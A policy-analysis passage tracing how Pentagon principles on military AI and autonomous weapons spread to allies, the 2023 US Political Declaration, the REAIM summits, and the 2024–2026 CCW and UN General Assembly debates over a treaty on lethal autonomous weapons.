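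The Pentagon's and NATO's reliability principles do not specify how many errors are too many, but anyone who tests a system has to decide. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists American agreements with 11 countries that let partners use each other's test sites for a fee. The partners are Australia, Canada and nine European countries, and do not include Japan or South Korea. An ally that tested its software by American methods might adopt the American limit on errors without writing it into a policy. The paper proposes using the agreements this way for AI but does not report that the practice was already common.

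Sharing data would work similarly, because partners who pool images to train a program have to agree on how to label them, what records to keep and who may see them. Beall said his personal goal for the Partnership was a framework for such sharing.

Arms purchases also spread American rules, because a country that buys an American system gets American decisions about what the operator can see and switch off. Foreign companies have a reason to meet American requirements too, since a Pentagon programme that tests equipment from allies led to purchases in 280 cases over 40 years. But European governments also buy from one another. When France, Germany and Spain set out to develop a combat aircraft together, engineers from Airbus and a German research institute looked for ethical guidelines for its AI. They found no suitable military standard, so they tried out the European Union's checklist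 for civilian AI. European funding can also favour stricter rules than the Pentagon's. The EU's defence fund does not finance lethal autonomous weapons, a condition the European Parliament insisted on.

Allies can also learn about American policy more directly, by sending staff to work on it. The Dutch defence ministry sent an officer to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to work on responsible AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said in a Pentagon news story published by Joint Base San Antonio that the department's guidelines and toolkits were being used by allies and partners, though she did not say which ones.

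Finally, some ministries have too few specialists to write their own rules. Stanley-Lockman suggests that several smaller allies were waiting for NATO's view to avoid drafting national policies that they would later have to rewrite. Such a ministry may adopt American wording without consulting the United States or knowing where the wording came from. It is also likely to adopt little beyond the wording. NATO has a review board that develops toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI, but members decide for themselves whether to use them. Horowitz's work on military innovation would predict this, since states can adopt a text more easily than they can acquire the means to apply it.

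NATO extended the six principles to autonomous systems in 2022 and restated them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Both steps came before the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order of January 2026, so they don't show whether the allies would keep to the principles if the Pentagon lost interest in them.

### What France, Australia and Britain wrote for themselves

In 2021 Stanley-Lockman sorted American allies by how much they had published about ethics and military AI, excluding autonomous weapons. France and Australia had the most developed views, Britain and Canada had emerging ones, and Germany and the Netherlands were only starting. Japan and South Korea had published nothing on the subject.

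France's military AI strategy appeared in September 2019, a month before the Defense Innovation Board made its recommendations, so it can't be a copy of them. Its central idea is "controlled AI", though the French word, *maîtrise*, refers more to mastery of the technology than to a person's control over a weapon. Much like the American principles, the strategy calls for systems that commanders can trust and for people to remain responsible. But it also treats control over algorithms and data as a matter of national independence, and describes a "stranglehold on AI exerted by China and the United States". France still accepted NATO's principles two years later. It could agree with the United States on how to test AI systems while trying to avoid buying them from American companies.

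The Australian case is more mixed. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report from the defence department, organises the subject under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It compares these headings with the American list, pairing "trust" with "reliable" and finding no American counterpart for "law". It also considers "contestability", an idea from Australia's civilian AI principles that people significantly affected by a system should be able to challenge its use or its results.

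Australia's report was not official policy, but it went further than the Pentagon's list by giving project managers a checklist and a table for rating risks. For the riskiest projects, contractors were to draw up a plan for dealing with legal and ethical problems. Stanley-Lockman considered these among the most concrete practices developed by any American ally, and advised the Pentagon to learn from them.

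Britain published its own principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, eight months after accepting NATO's. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* notes that the Pentagon issued its plan for carrying out the American principles in the same month. The five British principles cover much of the same ground, including responsibility, bias and reliability. But they call for clearly defined means of "human control", whereas NATO's text uses the American phrase "judgment and care". The British list also begins with "human-centricity", which is on neither the American list nor NATO's. A British directive of November 2024 explains that officials must identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of an attack, and assess what it would do to them.

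### Five national positions on autonomous weapons

General principles do not settle whether a weapon may pick its own targets, so Germany could accept NATO's list even though its governing parties had written a ban on lethal autonomous weapons into their coalition agreement. Only allies' decisions about weapons can show whether the American rule on weapons has spread.

Britain defined autonomous weapons before the Pentagon issued its directive. A 2011 doctrine paper reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher intent. No existing weapon could do this, so ministers could say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments, and the 2022 policy moved away from it. Britain now opposes weapons that select and attack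 targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which people can provide by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. This standard is close to the American one, and the Army drone described earlier could probably meet it.

France has a stricter rule than the United States, at least on paper. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and to allow partially autonomous ones under conditions, and the government has taken the same position. The American directive prohibits neither kind. The French ban is narrow, though, because it covers only machines that could set their own mission or change their own rules of engagement. A drone that searches a defined area for one model of launcher does neither, so France could treat it as partially autonomous.

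In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described its approach as a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life, from design and legal review through training to the orders for a particular mission. This resembles the American argument that people can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. But Australia uses the word "control", which American diplomats have tried to keep out of international texts.

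Japan had no public policy when Stanley-Lockman wrote, and has since moved further from the American rule than Britain or Australia has. Its government has told the United Nations that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. In June 2025 the defence ministry issued guidelines for research on equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk and review the riskier ones, and a weapon with no human involvement should not pass. The review partly resembles the Pentagon's, but senior Pentagon officials, unlike their Japanese counterparts, are allowed to approve such a weapon.

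South Korea has mostly set out its views in texts written with other governments. The "Blueprint for Action" from the summit it hosted in 2024 calls for "appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American standard. Of the five, South Korea seems closest to Washington, although it has committed to less in writing.

None of the five allies appears to have made "appropriate levels of human judgment" its own national standard. American influence is easier to find in joint proposals. In 2023, Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea joined the United States in proposing draft articles at the Geneva talks. The articles derived their limits on autonomous weapons from the existing law of war rather than from a general requirement of human control. France worked with Germany and other European states instead. Joint drafting is a documented channel for American influence, but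 it doesn't establish who persuaded whom. All four co-sponsors have modern armed forces that could use autonomous weapons, so they would have reason to resist a strict rule even if the Pentagon had never written its standard.

Israel's case suggests that close military ties may not be enough for a state to endorse American principles. Israel works closely with the United States on arms and intelligence, and it attended the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense. All five of the countries above had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration by November 2023 (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join not China*; U.S. State Department, 2023), but Israel was not on the list of endorsing states.

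Israel had joined the declaration by late November 2024, according to Penn's *Rules of Engagement*. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Israel confirmed that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration and, much as the declaration does, recommended "appropriate care" by personnel and oversight by senior officials. Israel was slow to adopt the American principles but did not refuse them. Few armed forces depend more on American weapons than Israel's, so its delay suggests that this dependence is not what spreads the principles.

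## The American declaration and the summits on military AI

NATO's members took up the Pentagon's AI principles through the alliance, but to reach other governments, the United States needed a text that any state could endorse. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the U.S. State Department published the Political Declaration, a list of non-binding measures for the military use of AI and autonomy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes it as an international version of the Pentagon's and NATO's texts. Eight months later, no other state had publicly endorsed it. The United States then cut the measures from 12 to ten and released the declaration again in November with other governments' support.

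### How domestic policy became an international text

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration and later explained it in a commentary with an Army lawyer, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). The commentary links measures B to E to particular American documents. The wording of the other measures is close enough to that of American documents to identify their likely sources.

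| Measure in the final version | Closest American source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and carry out the principles | The Pentagon's adoption of its own principles in 2020 | Covers every endorsing state |
| B. Steps such as legal reviews keep military AI within international law | The Pentagon's directive on the law of war | Legal review is only an example, and states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
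| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 | Covers more than weapons, but names no officials or stages |
| D. "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" principle | The Pentagon's word was "deliberate" |
| E. Staff exercise "appropriate care" | "Responsible" principle and the 2022 plan for applying it | No mention of "appropriate levels of judgment" |
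| F. Defence staff can understand and audit methods, data and design | "Traceable" principle | Almost the same |
| G. Users have enough training to know a system's limits | "Traceable" principle and the training rules in Directive 3000.09 | Adds a warning about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much |
| H. Systems have "explicit, well-defined uses" | "Reliable" principle | Adds that engineers should design for those uses |
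| I. Testing throughout a system's life | "Reliable" principle | Adds monitoring of systems that go on learning |
| J. Safeguards against failure, such as switching a system off | "Governable" principle | The off switch is only an example |

The United States wrote the declaration, but the changes between its two versions are more informative because other governments negotiated many of them. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the changes to bargaining over individual words. In the passage on bias, the first version used the Pentagon's phrase "deliberate steps", while the final one used "proactive steps", as NATO had in 2021. Depp takes this as a sign that states wanted to correct bias early. Allies may also have preferred wording they had already accepted, in which case the United States adopted NATO's edit of an American phrase.

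The more important cuts concerned human judgment and nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reported that the first version included the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* omits that phrase and asks for "context-informed judgments" by people who use or approve a system, so a government can endorse it without accepting the American standard for autonomous weapons. The revision also dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that some governments feared would legitimise those weapons.

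The declaration is also much less specific than the directive. If an endorsing state wanted to build the launcher-hunting drone described earlier, a senior official would have to oversee its development and deployment, but the declaration does not specify how many officials must approve it, at what stage, or what they must check. But it covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include software for intelligence, payroll and promotions.

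### Who endorsed it

The American declaration had 32 endorsements when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first ones on 1 November 2023. Three weeks later it had 47, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 for March 2024, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) gives 58 for the end of 2024.

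The declaration gained 15 endorsers in its first three weeks and only 11 in the following 13 months. Its 58 endorsers equal about 30% of the UN's membership, just short of the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink consider a rough minimum for a tipping point. Growth slowed near that level, whereas in a cascade it would speed up, though a year is a short time in which to expect a cascade.

According to Depp, more than half of the endorsers in early 2024 were European, and the rest included states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, such as Libya and the Dominican Republic. Most of the European endorsers belonged to NATO and had accepted very similar principles in 2021, so endorsing the declaration changed little for them. Depp warns that talking only to governments that already agree just records an existing norm. American influence would be easier to see in a state like Libya, which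 had no comparable commitment through NATO. But such a state may have signed mainly for good relations with Washington, and the declaration includes no way for outsiders to check whether its army has changed anything.

China, Russia, India and Pakistan did not sign the declaration. Some American allies were also slow to sign. In March 2024, Depp listed two of them among the countries the United States most needed to persuade: Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines, where it might want to base autonomous systems.

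### What the endorsing states did next

Endorsing states promised to carry out the measures, publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" on their progress. The United States invited them to a first meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of the 54 endorsers attended, along with 14 countries that had not endorsed the declaration.

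The states formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covers clearly defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, which covers training, documentation and care by staff. Austria led the one on oversight, which includes bias, legal reviews and supervision by senior officials.

The Pentagon supplied much of the material for the meeting. Its officials presented the 2020 principles and an online toolkit for applying them, and the toolkit's chief architect took questions from foreign delegates. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, not to impose American ones. She added that the United States could learn from Ukraine's wartime experience. The meeting gave the United States a documented channel to dozens of governments, which was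 more likely to change their procedures than the declaration's wording. If Horowitz is right that states lack the engineers and test ranges to apply what they copy, a free toolkit addresses at least part of the problem.

The groups were to report to a second full meeting in 2025. In October 2024 endorsing states presented their work at a UN event, which UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes as covering expert exchanges, shared practices and training. By February 2026 Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was referring to this kind of help as work "previously done" under the declaration. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the summits described below could take over some of it. The programme, unlike the declaration's text, seems to have depended on American staff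 and attention.

### The Hague and Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea, rather than the United States, started the REAIM summits on military AI, and invited companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, 57 governments agreed on a "Call to Action", in which they promised further dialogue and invited states to write national strategies and principles on military AI. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council backed it except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not back it.

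China endorsed the Call to Action but never the American declaration. The two are easy to confuse because both appeared at the same summit. The Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) wrongly gives the impression that China had backed neither of the first two summit texts.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by the end of 2024 | Author | No |
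| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at first, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a 20-point "Blueprint for Action". Palayer and Bruun report that it drew attention beyond weapons to AI that advises commanders and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations. It also included a promise on human control of nuclear weapons, which GZERO Media (2024) made its main news. China, India and Israel took part but did not endorse the text. The Japan Times (2024) counts Russia among the participants that refused, but according to Palayer and Bruun, the hosts had again not invited Russia.

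The total rose from 57 to 63 despite China's refusal, so a summit text could lose one of the two leading AI powers and still gain support.

### The American refusal in 2026

The hosts postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, when 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed the "Pathways to Action" at the summit. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, counted 40 by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of endorsers, had 45 names by July. The United States, which had backed both earlier texts, was not among them.

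This comes close to the test of influence in which the leading state reverses its policy while the technology stays the same. Many governments still endorsed the 2026 text, though most should have stopped if they had endorsed the earlier texts mainly to please Washington. They included Australia, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which had all followed the United States into the Political Declaration, and Pakistan, which had stayed out of it.

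Still, the number of endorsers fell by 18, from 63 at Seoul to 45 at A Coruña. Lower attendance might explain seven of the 18, since about 56 countries would have endorsed if the 85 at A Coruña had done so at the same rate as the 96 at Seoul. That leaves 11, and attendance may itself have fallen for political reasons. RSIS also blames the delay for some loss of momentum. It rejects the idea that UN talks had replaced the summits, since the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored those talks too.

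American withdrawal is the most obvious explanation. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of where they stand with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose. They also report that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than at Seoul. China's refusal in 2024 had done no visible harm, so the American refusal is the more likely explanation.

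The Spanish list gives this explanation some support. Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 24 are on it. The missing seven are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had good reason to avoid annoying Washington. But *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that all of the seven except Montenegro had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI in December, which the United States voted against. Those six were evidently willing to disagree with Washington then. Some of the seven may have become more cautious by February, or may not have attended.

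**Transatlantic strain** could account for such a change. Several delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears in the preceding weeks that the United States would annex Greenland, a Danish territory. Yet Denmark, which had the most serious quarrel with the United States, endorsed the text. The effect of the strain is also hard to separate from that of the American withdrawal, because the same administration caused much of both. A government might have stayed away because the United States had refused to sign, or because American policy in general had become unpredictable.

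More concrete wording put off some countries, according to Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process. The REAIM (2026) text is more detailed than its predecessors. It recommends risk assessments before deployment, audit trails, incident reporting and a responsible official in each government. States could also arrange visits to each other's facilities and set up crisis communications. The text also raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might arrive faster than methods for checking it.

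The commitments in the 2026 text are weak. It "invites" governments to act, its exchanges are voluntary, and governments need only share information where this is "consistent with national security". The American declaration is firmer, since its endorsers say they "will" implement the measures. A country that had already made that promise had little reason to fear the 2026 wording. The wording probably explains a few refusals, particularly by governments without the staff to carry out the recommendations, but not the American refusal.

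Much of the content was close to American policy. The text calls for legal reviews, training, testing within defined uses and human involvement that is "appropriate" to the context. It omits the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is in both the Pentagon's principles and the Political Declaration, but the United States could have asked for it. The passage noting the UN resolution that the United States had just opposed was probably more awkward for Washington.

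American diplomats had explained that opposition in the United States' *Explanation of vote*, which rejected any attempt by the UN to control AI but welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", a description that fits the REAIM summits. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (27 October 2025) goes further and objects to efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies". *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research report, connects the refusal at A Coruña with the complaint in the White House's 2025 AI plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. Together these statements suggest that the United States objects to international texts on AI in general rather than to particular sentences.

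The administration still presented American policy as a model for other countries to follow, though it no longer wanted to sign a common text with them. In the same explanation of its vote, it called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for AI.

China's reasons overlapped with the American ones. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese analyst, Jin, who argues that China needs room to develop its own military AI. Jin adds that both countries worry that rivals will sign such rules and then break them, since military secrecy makes cheating hard to detect. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, likewise described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which all states would be safer if they showed restraint,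 but each fears being the only one to do so. This dilemma already existed in 2024, when 63 states endorsed the Blueprint, so it can explain the later drop in endorsements only if the fear of falling behind had grown.

RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit, because the third ended without a host for the next. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle powers should carry on without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part. This is a change of approach for Horowitz, who sought foreign support for the American declaration while at the Pentagon.

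### The value of voluntary declarations

Supporters of voluntary declarations can point to their speed. The Political Declaration reached 47 endorsers in nine months. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, had gone on for more than a decade without agreement on how to define the weapons, as Palayer and Bruun note. Governments can also revise a declaration quickly when the technology changes, and use it to discuss software that the Geneva talks do not cover.

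The declaration progressed quickly partly because it left the difficult questions open. Six of its ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides what that means. The cuts made in 2023 brought in more governments but removed the most specific promises. The 2026 summit text likewise left out three of the five main recommendations of REAIM's expert commission, including a binding agreement on nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for talks, but it still lost endorsers.

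Another advantage is that states with advanced weapons take part. The United States, Britain, France, South Korea and Turkey have all endorsed the Political Declaration, and all have forces that could use autonomous weapons. A strict treaty might attract mainly states that have no such weapons to give up. But China, Russia and India have not endorsed the declaration, so it leaves out many of the states whose restraint would matter most. The Americans did get China to sign the same summit text as them in 2023, though the Dutch and South Korean hosts had organised the summit.

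Nobody checks whether endorsers keep their commitments. The transparency measure only requires that a state's own defence personnel can audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks stress that it gives outsiders no such right. If an endorsing army skipped its tests, other governments might learn of it only after an accident. Experts likewise told The Japan Times that endorsers of the Seoul text might not adhere to it. The promise to release information on progress could help, but a state may decide that very little is "appropriate".

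States can also leave as easily as they join. In 2026 the United States did not sign the new summit text, and it did not have to renounce the earlier ones, give notice or explain itself to a legislature. A treaty would have made such a reversal slower and more public but would not have prevented it. The same flexibility would let a later administration return quickly.

Campaigners object that such texts do too little good and also cause harm. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the first version of the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine such a treaty. Austria's example suggests that governments can support the declaration and still pursue a treaty. It agreed to lead the declaration's working group on oversight while sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons,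 and the declaration leaves talks in other forums open. But the declaration also lets governments that never wanted a treaty show concern about military AI without negotiating one.

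## The dispute at the United Nations over a treaty on autonomous weapons

The campaigners who dismiss voluntary declarations want a treaty on autonomous weapons instead. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding. A clear majority had wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia did not, and the convention's members decide by consensus.

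### Two standards

In April 2013, five months after the first version of Directive 3000.09 set the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British campaign group Article 36 was arguing for a different standard, that people should have "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. That month a coalition of campaign groups launched what is now Stop Killer Robots, and in May Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban.

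The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for new binding rules since 2021. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which armed forces use them. A person would have to be able to supervise them and step in. Diplomats call this mix of bans and limits the two-tier approach. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

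The imaginary Army drone that hunts for one model of missile launcher could be legal under the Red Cross's rules if it flew where there were few civilians and its operator could call it off. The Pentagon could approve it even if nobody could call it off. If the Army reprogrammed the drone to hunt for soldiers, the Red Cross would ban it, but the Pentagon could still approve it after a new review.

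American diplomats prefer to build on the existing law of war. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, they asked for several more years of expert work on how that law applies to autonomous weapons, and for voluntary exchanges between states about their practice. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a machine-generated transcript of the meeting.

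The best argument against a treaty is that the law of war already governs people's choices, whatever weapon they use. A commander may not attack civilians or cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and must take precautions. Sending a drone that cannot tell a crane lorry from a missile launcher into a crowded town would probably break those rules today. An early ban might also rule out weapons that would hit fewer civilians than a tired gunner would. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm to civilians.

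Singapore objected at the same meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Recent experience with the land mine treaty supports this. Russia never joined it, and in 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of its neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they would leave.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law sets duties without specifying what they require when a machine picks the target. For example, the law requires a commander to take precautions, but doesn't specify whether a weapon may search a hundred square kilometres for an hour. Austria warned that without a treaty, each government would settle such questions for itself. Rules can also work when they are adopted early. In 1995 the CCW's members, including the United States, agreed to ban blinding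 laser weapons before any army had made much use of them.

Supporters of a treaty start from the Red Cross's point that users cannot tell in advance what an autonomous weapon will hit. These users therefore cannot judge beforehand whether the likely civilian harm is acceptable, as the law requires. Campaigners also argue that a person rather than a sensor should decide whether someone dies. This moral argument would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so test results cannot settle it.

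Opponents of a treaty answer that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they set a weapon's limits, and that "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate", the American term. Both words are vague, but a treaty could at least spell out the limits. Verification is a harder problem. A software setting that no inspector sees may determine whether a drone waits for its operator's approval, so a state that obeyed a ban could not be sure that its enemies did. Compliance with voluntary standards is just as hard to check, but a state gives up less by following them.

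### What the consensus rule does

The CCW is a framework to which its 128 members add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. It has five protocols, the most recent from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The consensus rule also covers decisions about procedure. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other members restricted observers' participation. The members met informally instead, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that the next annual meeting used a shortened format with no general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

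Requiring consensus favours reluctant states, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the strictness of a new rule is measured from 0 (nothing new) to 10 (a broad ban), and that 126 of the 128 members would accept a 7 while the other two would accept no more than a 1. A two-thirds vote could adopt a rule of strictness 7, but consensus limits the members to 1. The majority could reject so weak a rule, but it would then get nothing, which is close to what the two reluctant states wanted anyway. Those two states don't have to persuade anyone, even if the other camp has grown from 60 members to 126.

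Many governments still want to keep the talks in the CCW because the main military powers belong to it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, cautioned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. India and South Korea also warned against parallel sets of rules.

### Whose words survived

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which include neither side's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". The principles require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They also state that "human-machine interaction", at various stages of a weapon's life, should keep its use lawful. The mention of various stages fits the American view that people can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, which appears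 to describe that year's talks, reports that both countries objected to references to human control.

The next round of drafting began in 2024 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The expert group's instructions were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). In den Bosch called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft.

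The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combined the rival standards in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also asked states to limit a weapon's targets, duration and area, much as the Red Cross had proposed. Other passages resembled the Pentagon's directive. They asked for understandable controls, doctrine and training to reduce "unintended engagements", a term from the directive. The United States had a clear way to introduce such wording, because it and several allies had proposed draft articles to the group in 2023.

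The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Some of the changes since December favoured the United States:

| Idea | Closest earlier source | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human role | American "judgment" and campaigners' "control" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| A "specific group of targets" chosen by people | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Absent | Included |
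| Ban on use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Red Cross proposals and existing law | Included | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Red Cross and campaigners | Included | Removed |
| Reliability | The Pentagon's 2020 principles, among others | Absent, but in a later draft | Removed |

The new word order in the first row makes "human" describe only judgment, so the report avoids the phrase "human control", which American diplomats had objected to for years.

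The phrase about a specific group of targets is the clearest sign of borrowing from the directive. In den Bosch said at the final session, according to the United Nations transcript, that it means targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked themselves, "for example, a particular formation". A system that chooses from a category of targets still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon makes the same distinction, and its example is a particular formation of enemy tanks. The shared example is stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared distinction, which two groups of lawyers could have reached separately.

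The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon is broader than the directive's in one respect. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without its operator's intervention. In den Bosch stressed that a system's purpose does not matter, whereas the Pentagon classifies some missiles partly by the procedures their crews follow. The December draft required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final report requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this change could make a distant sensor part of a weapon merely because its data may feed into an attack, and that states might then have to conduct a legal review of the sensor.

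*The Washington Post* reported the deletions on 26 September, citing documents and three people who knew about the talks. In its account, as summarised in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the final 15 hours and cut a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) reports that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

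All three articles depend on the same newspaper report, but speeches at the September meeting support it. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had appeared in all the earlier drafts. The December draft contains none of these words, so drafters must have added them, or put them back, in 2026.

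"Reliable" and "traceable" are two of the Pentagon's five principles for AI. If the newspaper's account is right, American diplomats helped delete from an international text a word that their own defence department had adopted and NATO had copied. Other states had not opposed it. The United States may have been willing to require that its own weapons be reliable, but not wanted other governments to judge whether they were. It was also revising its directive at the time and may not have wanted to commit itself.

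Turkey openly stated a similar concern. It accepted the report on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard, and that passages containing the word "must" only described duties that each state already had. Neither Turkey nor the United States has joined the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. Both have reason to fear that repeating a treaty's rules in a consensus text could eventually make them seem binding on every state.

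### Votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Austria has led resolutions on autonomous weapons there each year since 2023. They go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
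| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions grew more demanding. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third looked ahead to negotiations. Løvold reports that the October 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The stronger wording may have put off the United States, but the change of administration in January 2025 probably mattered more. The United States also opposed the separate resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one the year before.

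These votes are another test of whether other states follow when the leading state reverses its position. Support fell by only five votes after the American change and then rose by seven. The only other states to vote no in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. None of the 31 other NATO members voted no, although all had accepted principles modelled on the Pentagon's. Israel had abstained in 2023, so it may have followed Washington, but it also has its own reasons for resisting limits on autonomous weapons.

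A vote for a resolution commits a government to little, and many of the 163 governments would be much more cautious about signing a treaty. The campaigners count supporters by a somewhat stricter standard. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 there were more than 70, including 66 that belonged to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

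### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what the expert group would do next. In October seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028.

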